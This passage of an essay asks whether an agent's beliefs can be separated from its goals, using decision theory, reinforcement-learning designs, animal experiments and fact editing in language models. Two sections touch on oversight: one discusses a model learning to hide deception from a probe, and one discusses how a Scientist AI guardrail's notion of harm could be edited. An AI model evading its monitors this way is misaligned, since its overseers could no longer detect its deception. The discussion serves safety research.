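| Alice handles it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Bob handles it | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −0.86 |
| Rejected | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both measures of value put the rows in the same order. In the second description, Eve is much more confident of acceptance, but acceptance pleases her less and rejection hurts her more. Samet and Schmeidler prove that, in general, the possible descriptions lie along a line, and that the more optimistic the probabilities are, the less "content" the utilities must be. In this example, $c$ can be any number between −1 and 1, so Eve's probability of acceptance could be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

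Some of her beliefs stay the same. If the journal accepts the paper, the probability that Alice handled it is 0.8 in both descriptions (0.4/0.5 and 0.6/0.75). Samet and Schmeidler show that the same holds for all probabilities conditional on the outcomes Eve cares about. The formula also doesn't change $P$ wherever $V$ is 0. We can therefore use preferences of this kind to work out the probability of something that would be neither good news nor bad, and could recognise an edit to such a belief. Unfortunately, the beliefs that matter most in safety work tend to be about things the system cares about.

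A graph shows why the ranking stays the same. Each proposition is an arrow that goes right by its probability and up by its probability times its value, so the arrow's slope is the proposition's value. Acceptance is (0.5, 0.5) and rejection is (0.5, −0.5). Combining two propositions that can't both be true adds their arrows. The transformation moves the tip of each arrow sideways by $c$ times its height, taking acceptance to (0.75, 0.5) and rejection to (0.25, −0.5). This changes the slopes but keeps their order. Since preferences depend only on this order, they don't determine exactly which direction on the graph is probability. The main restriction is that every arrow must have a positive component in the chosen direction.

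A ranking that comes from dividing one number by another can also come from other pairs of numbers, and calling the bottom number a probability doesn't make it one. I think this supports the conclusion about choices, rather than reducing it to a mathematical trick. We may have good reasons to prefer $P$ to $P'$, for instance if the journal accepts half of all papers and Eve knows it, but those reasons come from outside her ranking. Altered probabilities can also be useful. Option traders use "risk-neutral" probabilities, which typically exaggerate the chance of bad outcomes, to calculate prices as if investors didn't mind risk.

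### Does the simplest explanation win?

A general preference for simplicity isn't enough to tell beliefs and goals apart, even though most people would find it strange for an agent to care 2.5 times as much about everything if the left room is empty, and would prefer the simpler explanation that its probability had changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a planner and a reward function. They assume an observer who knows the environment perfectly and also knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. The reward function says how good each action is in each situation, and the planner turns it into a policy. The planner includes every kind of error, including false beliefs, so it covers both $B$ and $D$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because one possible planner ignores the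 reward function and always outputs that policy.

Suppose an agent always takes coffee when it could have had tea. At least four explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 10 | 6 |
| Choose the lowest reward | −10 | −6 |
| Choose the highest reward | 1 for whatever the agent does | 0 for whatever it doesn't do |
| Choose coffee regardless | 0 | 0 |

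Armstrong and Mindermann compare these explanations by complexity, which they measure as the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The last two explanations in the table are close to this minimum because they need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. The explanation with the signs reversed is about as simple as the original because it adds only two minus signs.

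This argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as choosing the largest number or reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single character, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The further claim that the explanations people would accept are much more complex than the minimum is a conjecture, though the case for it is good. For example, a realistic account of human planning would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

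Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what somebody wants must share assumptions about how wants relate to actions. They call these normative assumptions, and say that people could not learn them from any amount of observation.

The problem is slightly smaller for researchers who compare a model before and after an edit. Suppose an agent values tea at 6, and an edit lowers the value it places on coffee from 10 to 5, so it switches to tea. An observer who assumes the agent seeks the lowest reward will conclude that the reward for coffee rose from −10 to −5, leaving tea the lowest at −6. This observer is wrong about what the agent wants but right that the edit changed a goal. The other two explanations are a bigger problem. Under one, the agent is rewarded for doing whatever it does, so every edit that changes behaviour counts as a goal edit, even the correction of a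 false belief. Under the other, the agent follows its policy regardless of reward, so no edit counts as a goal edit.

### What makes the answer unique again

All three results start from limited information, and each kind of extra information removes some of the alternatives.

The simplest remedy is to use an outcome whose value doesn't depend on the state. If a pound is worth the same to someone in rain and in sunshine, and they would rather win it if it rains than if it's sunny, they think rain is more likely. Smolin and Wilder's bets assumed that a point was worth the same to the model whether or not the patient had kidney disease. That assumption is plausible in their case, but choices can't confirm it. Frank Ramsey, who anticipated much of Savage's approach, relied on events that the agent doesn't care about either way. Baccelli objects that this largely assumes the problem doesn't arise.

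Actions that change the probabilities of states can help more. Suppose the umbrella carrier could take a free trip to a town where it never rains. Going there without the umbrella is worth 3 in the first description. To give the same value with its utility of 7.5, the second description would need the probability of dry weather in the town to be 0.4, and the probability of rain would still have to be 0. These probabilities don't add up to 1, so the second description fails.

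The economist Drèze works out how much variation this method needs. A sailor is about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores, and there may be no storm, a storm with minor damage, or a storm that brings down the mast. With three states, the sailor's choices must involve three sets of probabilities, none of which is a weighted combination of the others. Taking on a crew makes losing the mast less likely if there is a storm, but doesn't affect whether there is one. Tomorrow's forecast provides information about the storm. Together the crew and the forecast provide enough variation, but neither does alone. The method assumes that taking on a crew doesn't change how bad it is to lose the mast. It also assumes that the probabilities of the possible forecasts are known independently, because otherwise a forecast would have the same weakness as the smell of coffee.

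Researchers who build an agent's environment can provide actions like these much more easily than an economist can. For instance, they can let the agent give up some reward to fill the left room with coffee, and vary how well this works.

Departures from expected utility also help separate beliefs from utilities. Mononen describes the failure to separate them as a "knife-edge case" that arises because expected utility is linear in probabilities. An extremely cautious person who has no idea how likely an injury is, and who judges each insurance policy by its worse result, will buy insurance until being injured with the payout is exactly as good as being healthy after paying the premium. The purchase therefore reveals two outcomes of equal value in different states, which Savage's method lacked.

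More generally, such agents can be represented as using different probabilities to evaluate different acts. Baccelli shows that this variation can identify beliefs in the same way as actions that influence the states, if it is rich enough and utilities don't also vary with the act. But probabilities recovered this way may mix what the agent believes with how much it dislikes uncertainty. Language models may well depart from expected utility, but it would take separate evidence to show that they do so in a way that helps identify their beliefs.

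The remedies for Jeffrey's theory are somewhat different. One is to assume that the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then $cV + 1$ can stay positive for all of them only when $c$ is 0, so the probabilities are unique. Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what such preferences would be like. Samet and Schmeidler get uniqueness by considering many acts instead of one. Eve would rank the possible news after submitting to one journal, then after submitting to another, and so on. If these rankings agree in certain ways, a single pair of probabilities and utilities fits them all.

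Researchers can also measure beliefs separately. Taking an umbrella in the rain contributes 2 to the umbrella's expected utility in both descriptions, so if the person gives rain a probability of 0.5, the outcome must be worth 4. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs information beyond choices. The solution he examines, by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, uses preferences between hypothetical situations that nobody could offer. With a language model, researchers can ask for a probability or estimate one with a probe, and then fit utilities to the model's choices. This works only if the measured belief is the one that guides the model's actions, and a model that reports a wall and then walks into it gives some reason to doubt that.

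Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs, but both lead her to call. Watching her play when she knows his hand would help, although an observer would still need assumptions about how she plans.

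If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were high or when they were low. We could then tell what her goal was, which we can't do from her single action. This would work only if the program's variables meant what their names suggested, and a neural network's activations have no names.

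### Same choices, different agents

Even if choices alone can't reveal what an agent believes, there may still be a fact about it. Whether there is depends partly on what beliefs are. The dispute over whether utilities are real or only summarise choices also applies to probabilities, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls the two sides realists and constructivists. Constructivists think the two descriptions of the umbrella carrier mean the same thing, while realists think they may describe two different minds that make the same choices.

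Realists don't have to treat every difference in the numbers as a real one. For example, we could represent a length of $m$ metres by the number $10^m$. We would then multiply the numbers for two rods laid end to end instead of adding them, but the rods would be no different. The draft proposes that two theories of an agent are equivalent if we can translate between them in a similar way, using one fixed rule for the belief numbers and another for the utility numbers. Multiplying every probability by 10 passes this test. Moving between the two umbrella descriptions fails it, because the rule for beliefs would have to turn 0.5 into 0.8 for rain and into 0.2 for dry weather. The transformation of Eve's beliefs fails for the same reason, since it turns 0.5 into both 0.75 and 0.25.

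Two simple programs show what such a difference could be. One stores the first umbrella description and the other stores the second, and both multiply probabilities by utilities and choose the option with the higher total. They make the same choices on every bet on the weather. If we overwrite the stored probability of rain with 0.6 in both, the first program calculates 2.8 for taking the umbrella and 1.2 for going without, so it takes the umbrella. The second calculates 2.5 and 3, so it goes without. Each program had been using a particular probability, although its choices didn't reveal which one. A third program might store only the products (2 and 0.5 for the umbrella, 0 and 1.5 for going without), and then, as with the list of recorded choices, there would be no probability to overwrite.

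## What internal structure makes them separable?

Standard designs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, differ in much the same way as the umbrella programs. The agent takes actions to move between states, such as the rooms of a maze, and some states give a reward. To choose well, it has to learn where its actions lead and how rewarding each state is. Knowing where actions lead is a kind of belief, and a state's reward works roughly like a utility.

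### Three kinds of agent

A model-based agent stores the two separately. It has a table of transitions, in which $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a table of rewards, $R$. It combines them only when it has to choose. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

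For each action, the agent takes every state the action might lead to, adds that state's reward to the value of continuing from it, and averages the results. It then keeps the highest average. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but it is 1 in these examples. If an engineer overwrites an entry of $T$ to record that a door is locked, every plan that used the door changes the next time the agent does the calculation. Overwriting a state's reward in $R$ likewise changes every plan that led to that state.

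A model-free agent stores neither table. It keeps one number for each action in each state, an estimate of all the reward that will follow, and adjusts that number after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)]$$

Here $R(s')$ is the reward the agent has just received, and $\eta$ sets how far the stored value moves. This rule is called Q-learning. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, recommends it for cases where the transitions are unknown or take too much computation to simulate. But a stored value of 5 might stand for a guaranteed reward of 5 or a 50% chance of 10, and the agent, like the umbrella program that stored only products, keeps no record of which.

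The third design uses a successor representation. The agent stores $R$, but instead of one-step transitions it stores a table $M$, in which $M(s,\tilde{s})$ is the number of future visits it expects to make to state $\tilde{s}$ if it starts from $s$. To get the value of a state, it multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward for a visit and adds up the results, so that $V = MR$. The formula comes from adding up rewards one step at a time. If $T_\pi$ is the table of one-step transitions when the agent follows its usual policy $\pi$, then

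$$V = T_\pi R + \gamma T_\pi^2 R + \gamma^2 T_\pi^3 R + \dots = (T_\pi + \gamma T_\pi^2 + \gamma^2 T_\pi^3 + \dots)\,R = MR$$

The bracketed term contains all the information about where the agent will go and none about reward. Because the agent has computed this term in advance, it can evaluate a state with almost as little computation as a model-free agent.

### Swapping rewards and swapping routes

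An experiment that Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017 can distinguish these agents. A learner discovers that room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10, while room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $1. The experimenter then changes either the rewards or the routes and lets the learner explore again, but only from rooms 3 and 4 onwards. In one version, the two rewards swap places. In the other, the rewards stay put, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Finally, the learner chooses between rooms 1 and 2, neither of which it has visited since the change, and room 2 is now the better choice in both versions.

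The model-based agent gets both right. It changes two entries of $R$ in the first case and four entries of $T$ in the second (rooms 3 and 4 each lose one route and gain another). It then recalculates from the beginning and finds $1 beyond room 1 and $10 beyond room 2.

The model-free agent gets both wrong. Each room has only one way forward, so the agent stores one value per room, and the update rule changes only the value of the room it has just left. After the second phase, the agent correctly values room 3 at 1 and room 4 at 10. But it still values room 1 at 10 and room 2 at 1, because it would have to walk through those rooms again to correct those values.

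The successor agent gets one right. Its row of $M$ for room 1 contains one expected visit to room 3 and one to room 5. When the rewards swap, the agent learns that $R(5) = 1$ and $R(6) = 10$, so $V(1)$ falls to 1 and $V(2)$ rises to 10. When the routes swap, it updates $M$ by a rule like the model-free one:

$$M(s,\tilde{s}) \leftarrow M(s,\tilde{s}) + \eta\,[\mathbb{1}(s'=\tilde{s}) + \gamma M(s',\tilde{s}) - M(s,\tilde{s})]$$

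The term $\mathbb{1}(s'=\tilde{s})$ is 1 if the agent has just arrived in $\tilde{s}$ and 0 otherwise. This rule also changes only the row for the room just left. The row for room 3 now predicts a visit to room 6, but the row for room 1 still predicts a visit to room 5, so the agent still values room 1 at 10.

| | Rooms 1 and 2 after training | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
|---|---|---|---|
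| Model-based | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Successor | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Model-free | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |

After the routes swap, the successor agent expects room 3 to lead to room 6 if it starts in room 3, but to room 5 if it starts in room 1. No single belief about room 3 accounts for both expectations, so no $B'$ would make this a clean belief edit. To make the edit clean, an engineer would have to find and correct every row that depended on the old route.

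### A map drawn by old goals

Changing the successor agent's rewards is not always a clean goal edit, because $M$ counts the visits the agent expects to make under its old policy. Suppose room 3 had a second exit, leading to an empty cupboard. A trained agent never goes there, so its expected number of visits from room 1 is zero. If someone puts $100 in the cupboard and the agent learns of it, the new reward adds 0 × 100 to the value of room 1, which stays at 10.

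Carvalho and colleagues show how much the policy matters in a small grid. An agent that wanders at random expects 0.16 discounted visits to a certain square on the shortest path to the goal. An agent that always takes the shortest path expects 0.66 discounted visits to that square and none to squares off the path. The grid is the same for both agents, so their tables differ only because they behave differently. Dennett's test for a belief was that the information should be equally useful to agents with different motives. $M$ partly fails this test, because an agent that has always fetched coffee has a good map mainly of the places on the way to coffee.

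One remedy is to store several maps. In a version called successor features, the agent describes each state by a few features and has a vector $w$ that says how much it currently wants each of them. Carvalho and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows how to open a fridge, which leads to an apple and milk, and a drawer, which leads to a fork and a knife. To fetch milk, the agent sets $w$ to 1 for milk and 0 for the rest. The fridge then scores 1 and the drawer 0, so the agent opens the fridge. Setting $w$ to 1 for only the fork sends it to the drawer instead. This design comes about as close as any of these to having a goal that someone could overwrite in one place. If the new $w$ is a weighted combination of the old ones, the agent provably does at least as well as it would by sticking to any one of its stored behaviours. It still can't get anything that none of those behaviours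 leads to, and moving the milk to the drawer would mislead it just as swapping the routes did.

### What people do

In the first experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, 58 people each played twenty games like the one with six rooms. After watching the sequences, they rated how strongly they preferred one starting point to the other. Their preferences shifted more when the rewards had swapped than when the routes had (t = 2.89, p < 0.01), but they still shifted much more after the routes swapped than in control games where nothing had changed (t = 9.05, p < 0.001). A pure successor agent's preferences would not have shifted after the routes swapped, and a pure model-based agent's would have shifted equally in both cases. The researchers concluded that people use a mixture of the two strategies.

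People might instead plan like a model-based agent but learn about routes more slowly than they learn about money. The second experiment controlled for this with a condition the researchers called policy revaluation. People steered a character through the rooms of a castle, and the best reward during training lay beyond room 3. Later, a large new reward appeared in a room beyond room 2, which they had learned to avoid. No route had changed, so a planner who was only slow to learn routes should have adapted well. A successor agent should have failed, because it had expected almost no visits to the room with the new reward.

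The 88 people who had learned the task found this hard. Their odds of switching their first move were about 1.9 times as high after an ordinary reward change as after policy revaluation, and about 2.2 times as high as after a change of route. The difference between policy revaluation and route changes was not significant. That seemed good evidence that people store something like $M$.

A larger study has since weakened this evidence. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) gave 520 people a maze with ten states, set in either a virtual bar or a virtual flat. People again adapted to reward changes far more easily than to route changes, with odds of switching 25 times as high. But this time they handled policy revaluation about as well as any other reward change, so this control no longer counted as evidence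 against slow learning of routes.

Musial and colleagues prefer the explanation that participants, who had to try every path once before they could choose freely, may have formed a map of the visits they would make if they picked their way at random. Such a map gives every room some expected visits, so a new reward in any room can affect people's choices. A model using this map fitted individual choices slightly better than a planner with two learning rates. People also answered faster after route changes than after reward changes (about 552 versus 599 milliseconds), although a planner would have had more to work out after a route change. In 2017, participants had answered more slowly after route changes. The researchers added the random map after seeing the results and don't rule out the planner. They suggest giving people more practice after the change, because a planner would eventually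 learn the new routes while a successor learner would not.

If people store a random map, their beliefs are less entangled with their goals than the 2017 results suggested. The map would still be hard to correct one route at a time, but it would not depend on what they used to want.

Partial success after a route change doesn't prove that a learner stores one-step transitions either, because an agent with no separate table of transitions can also partly adapt. The successor agent in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) keeps track of which entries of $M$ tend to change together. During training, its predictions from rooms 1 and 3 had always changed together. So when it later saw room 3 lead to room 6, it also raised its expectation of reaching room 6 from room 1, without replaying old experience or simulating anything.

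### Changing what a rat wants

The money experiments did not change what people wanted. A person who finds $1 where there used to be $10 has learned a fact but likes money as much as before. The first swap changes how much an outcome is worth only if the outcomes are defined as rooms; if they are sums of money, both swaps change beliefs. The experiments are still good evidence about whether people store the worth of places separately from the routes between them, but experiments on rats come closer to editing a goal.

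The classic method is outcome devaluation. In an early experiment by Adams, which *Investigating habits* describes, animals learned to press a lever for food. Adams then made them dislike the food by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. If each press had still delivered the food, a rat could have learned from the lever itself that pressing was now unpleasant. Without the food, it could press less only by combining what it already knew about the lever with its new dislike of the food. Animals with moderate training did press less. Those with much longer training pressed as before, a result that a long series of later studies replicated, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*.

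Nausea, as in the oyster example, may change a belief as well as a desire. The rat may find the food disgusting, or it may have learned that the food makes it ill. Letting the rat eat its fill avoids this problem because it makes the food less attractive without teaching the rat anything new about it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which pressing a lever earns food pellets and pulling a chain earns sugar solution. The animal then eats as much as it likes of one of the two. If it acts for the sake of the outcome, it should now favour the action that earns the other food, which a general loss of appetite or energy would not explain.

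Contingency degradation changes the belief instead. The experimenter starts delivering the food whether or not the animal presses, so the food is as good as before but pressing no longer makes much difference, and the animal presses less. Researchers can again compare two actions. The procedure in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* weakens the link between one action and its food, while both actions still earn what they did before.

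Dickinson and Balleine define goal-directed action by these two sensitivities. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that, in their view, such an action combines knowledge of its outcome with the value of that outcome. It can break down if either is impaired or if the animal fails to combine them. This is close to saying that $B$ and $U$ have separate causal effects and $D$ combines them. A habit is an action that a situation triggers directly. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, overtrained rats and people seem insensitive to both procedures, so editing either the belief or the desire appears to leave their behavior unchanged.

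The usual computational account, from Daw and colleagues in 2005, treats goal-directed action as model-based and habit as model-free. The brain supposedly runs both systems and follows whichever gives more certain estimates. Model-free estimates take a lot of experience to become reliable, so the brain follows them only after long training. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, found a similar connection in people. Those who relied more on model-based learning stayed more sensitive to devaluation.

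Carvalho and colleagues point out that devaluation changes only rewards, and a successor agent can adapt to that. A rat that stops pressing for food it dislikes may therefore have no step-by-step model of its cage. Contingency degradation can't show whether it has one either, because the animal directly experiences the new relation between pressing and food at the lever. The successor agent failed only when the change was further along a path it had not walked since the change.

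Whether beliefs and goals are separable can depend on how long an agent has trained, even when its behaviour looks the same. A rat may press a lever the same way on its tenth day of training and months later, but a change in the value of food would affect only the earlier behaviour. Separability may also depend on the setting. Participants in Musial and colleagues' study seemed to rely more on model-free values in the virtual bar than in the flat, whether or not they were heavy drinkers. Anyone who runs tests like these on trained maze networks or language models would therefore need to repeat them at different stages of training and in different contexts.

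### Training desires with a different signal

An engineer doesn't have to accept whatever structure ordinary training produces. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a design based on his view of the human brain, in which beliefs and desires sit in different places and learn from different signals. The belief side learns by predicting what will happen. The desire side is a function that takes a thought or plan from the belief side and gives it a score, positive for good and negative for bad, and it learns from reward. In a version that Byrnes admits is oversimplified, the function is linear:

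$$\text{score} = w \cdot b$$

where $b$ is the list of numbers that represents the thought and $w$ is a list of learned weights. This has the same form as the successor agent's $V = MR$.

Byrnes wanted to solve a problem that can arise when developers train a language model by penalizing it whenever a probe detects deception in its activations. The penalty can change any of the model's weights, including those that produce the activations the probe reads, so the model may learn to represent deception in a form the probe misses instead of learning not to deceive. In Byrnes's design, the penalty changes only $w$, so it can make a deceptive plan less attractive but can't directly rewrite the thoughts that the probe reads. He thinks human compassion works like this, because the belief that a distant friend is suffering can be unpleasant in itself, though the unpleasantness doesn't directly erase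 the belief.

Byrnes acknowledges that desires can still affect beliefs indirectly. An agent's desires determine where it goes and what it pays attention to, and therefore what its belief side learns from. For example, someone who finds bad news about a friend painful may stop asking about them. Byrnes later added another problem. Suppose the belief side already contains two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. The penalty won't create the second plan, but if the agent happens to try that plan and isn't caught, reward will make the agent more likely to repeat it. He considers the approach worth studying but not a complete solution, and accepts that it may not work at all.

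The scores may also contain beliefs. Reward teaches the agent to favor plans that have worked, and many plans work only because of some fact. An agent that has often found coffee in the left room may come to give the thought of that room a high score. The score then includes the belief that there is coffee there, as a model-free value does. If someone corrects the belief, the score may stay high until the agent has gone to the room a few times and found no coffee. To avoid this, the function would have to score final outcomes and leave the belief side to work out what leads to them, and training by reward doesn't by itself guarantee that.

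A change on the belief side could also alter the goals without changing $w$. If further learning reorganised $b$ so that the number representing cheese came to represent yellow blocks as well, the same weights would make the agent want yellow blocks.

### Choosing which weights can learn

Byrnes regards the separation of beliefs from desires as a major difference between brains and language models. Ordinary training runs each example through the whole network, measures the error, and works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed. These contributions are called gradients, and training adjusts all the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, propose blocking some of the gradients, depending on the example. In a simple form of their method, a layer with output $a$ passes on

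$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. Whatever the mask $m$ is, $x$ equals $a$, so the network's output for that example doesn't change. Only the learning does. Where $m$ is 1 the gradient passes back as usual, and where $m$ is 0 it stops. By choosing a different $m$ for different examples, a developer decides which part of the network learns from which data.

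Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstructs the pictures from it. They sent the gradients for digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and those for digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a strong result because a network trained on one set of digits normally learns a code that also works for the other. They also had to penalise large numbers in the code to encourage the two halves to specialise.

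They also trained an agent with reinforcement learning to reach two kinds of square in a grid, called diamond and ghost, and routed what it learned about each into a separate module. Removing the ghost module afterwards made the agent favour diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. This cleanly removes one goal and leaves the other, but it doesn't separate a goal from a belief.

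In response to Byrnes's design, others have suggested using the method for that harder case, by letting reward update only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a network has such weights, or whether forcing it to have them would make it perform much worse. Developers might need to impose the structure from the start of training, or they might be able to find suitable weights later.

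Another of Cloud and colleagues' results suggests that some entanglement would remain. They trained a language model with 303 million weights and sent the gradients for the word "California" into a single number in its residual stream. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they hadn't routed those words. This effect, which they call absorption, helps with removing a dangerous ability because the labels don't have to cover every relevant example. But it could make beliefs harder to separate from desires. A module that learns from reward to want coffee might also absorb facts about cups, cafés and the left room, and deleting the module would then delete those facts too.

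Labeling the training data is another difficulty. Digits fall into obvious groups, but a sentence such as "the brakes failed and luckily nobody was hurt" conveys both facts and values. The method also controls only where learning happens. During use, the two parts still pass activations to each other, so one could come to depend on the other in unplanned ways. The reward and route swaps would be a good test of whether the split worked.

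### A world model with no goals of its own

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take the separation furthest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they propose building only the belief side. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities based on those theories, but it would not pursue anything. They argue that it could predict agents, including deceptive ones, without being an agent itself. In Chalmers's terms, it would represent many goals as content but would not take the attitude of wanting towards any of them.

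One intended use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. An agent proposes an action $a$, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) > \epsilon$$

where people choose the threshold $\epsilon$ according to how much risk they will tolerate. The probability comes from the model and the tolerance from outside it. A factual correction should therefore change only the left-hand side, and a change in caution only the right.

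Bengio and colleagues address the risk that goals could re-emerge. A forecast can influence what it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. A system trained on whether its forecasts came true might therefore learn to pursue accuracy by making forecasts that help make themselves come true. To prevent this, they propose keeping the training objective independent of any interaction with the world and having the model answer questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They expect more computing power to bring such a system closer to the single best solution of its training objective, making it both safer and more accurate. This is a research plan, and the argument depends on training finding that solution rather than a model with a hidden goal that gives similar answers.

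A model without goals can also become part of a system that has them. If a program uses the model to estimate how likely each available action is to produce coffee, then carries out the action with the highest estimate, the two together form a model-based agent whose goal is to produce coffee. This agent's beliefs and goals would be unusually easy to edit separately, since the program's query sets the goal, but that would not make the agent safe if the query set a dangerous one.

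The guardrail has a similar weakness in how it defines "harm". To estimate the probability of harm, the model needs an account of what counts as harm, and that account is part of its beliefs even though it functions as a value. Suppose an edit leads the model to judge that secretly adding a mild sedative to a town's water would harm nobody. If the edit changed what the model expects the drug to do, it gave the model a false belief about chemistry. If the model still expects everyone to become drowsy but no longer counts that as harm, the guardrail now enforces different values, even though its threshold is unchanged.

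## What does editing a fact change?

A model-based agent keeps its beliefs in a table, so an engineer can make it treat a door as locked by overwriting an entry. Language models contain no such table, but in 2022 researchers introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that treats part of a language model as if it were one. Newer methods have replaced ROME, but it is still the clearest example of a located edit, in which someone finds where a network seems to store a fact and changes the weights there.

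### Overwriting one association

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's activations separately. To see which parts matter for recalling a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They repeated the run with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. Then they kept the noise but restored the original activations at a single layer and token. If the right answer came back, those activations must have carried the information.

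Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed much more to the recovery than attention did. The results of this procedure, called causal tracing, suggested that middle-layer MLPs work as a key-value store. The key is a pattern of activations that identifies the subject, and the value is an output that supplies the subject's attributes. The last step inside an MLP multiplies the key $k$ by a weight matrix $W$, so the value is $Wk$.

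Suppose we want to move the Space Needle to Paris. We first need its key, $k_*$, which we get by showing the model the name after 50 short random snippets of text and averaging the patterns. Next we search for a new value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's usual output. The search penalises values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Needle remains the same sort of thing. Finally we look for new weights $\hat{W}$ that turn $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

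$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. To see what the edit does to some other subject, multiply $\hat{W}$ by that subject's key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + r\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad r = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the Space Needle, $r$ is 1 and the output is exactly $v_*$. For other subjects, $r$ measures how much their keys overlap with the Needle's. If we ignore $C$ and use two-number keys, with (1, 0) for the Needle, the output for a subject with key (0, 1) doesn't change. The output for a subject with key (0.6, 0.8) changes 60% as much as the Needle's, and the model may start placing that subject in Paris too.

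Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it still gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary finetuning on the same statements reduced that figure to 40.4%. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but the edit did not change the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan.

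ROME is better described as changing what the model recalls when it reads a particular name than as changing what it believes, because the edits worked in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Someone who came to believe that the Needle was in Paris would also stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle.

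### Where the network keeps a fact

An edit can change a fact even when it targets a different layer from the one where causal tracing locates the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts known to the model GPT-J. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually work, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME, one such method, still changed them. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

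Edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to recall them from noisy input, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. Since each layer adds to the same residual stream, a change at one layer may override what others have contributed. Both studies used small models and short factual prompts, but the result held for several editing methods and a second dataset.

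Where a fact is stored is therefore a poor basis for defining a belief edit. An engineer can change what a model recalls without touching the weights where the fact seems to be stored, and a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights held the fact. The same would apply to goals. If changing some weights makes an agent stop seeking coffee, its liking for coffee may remain in other weights.

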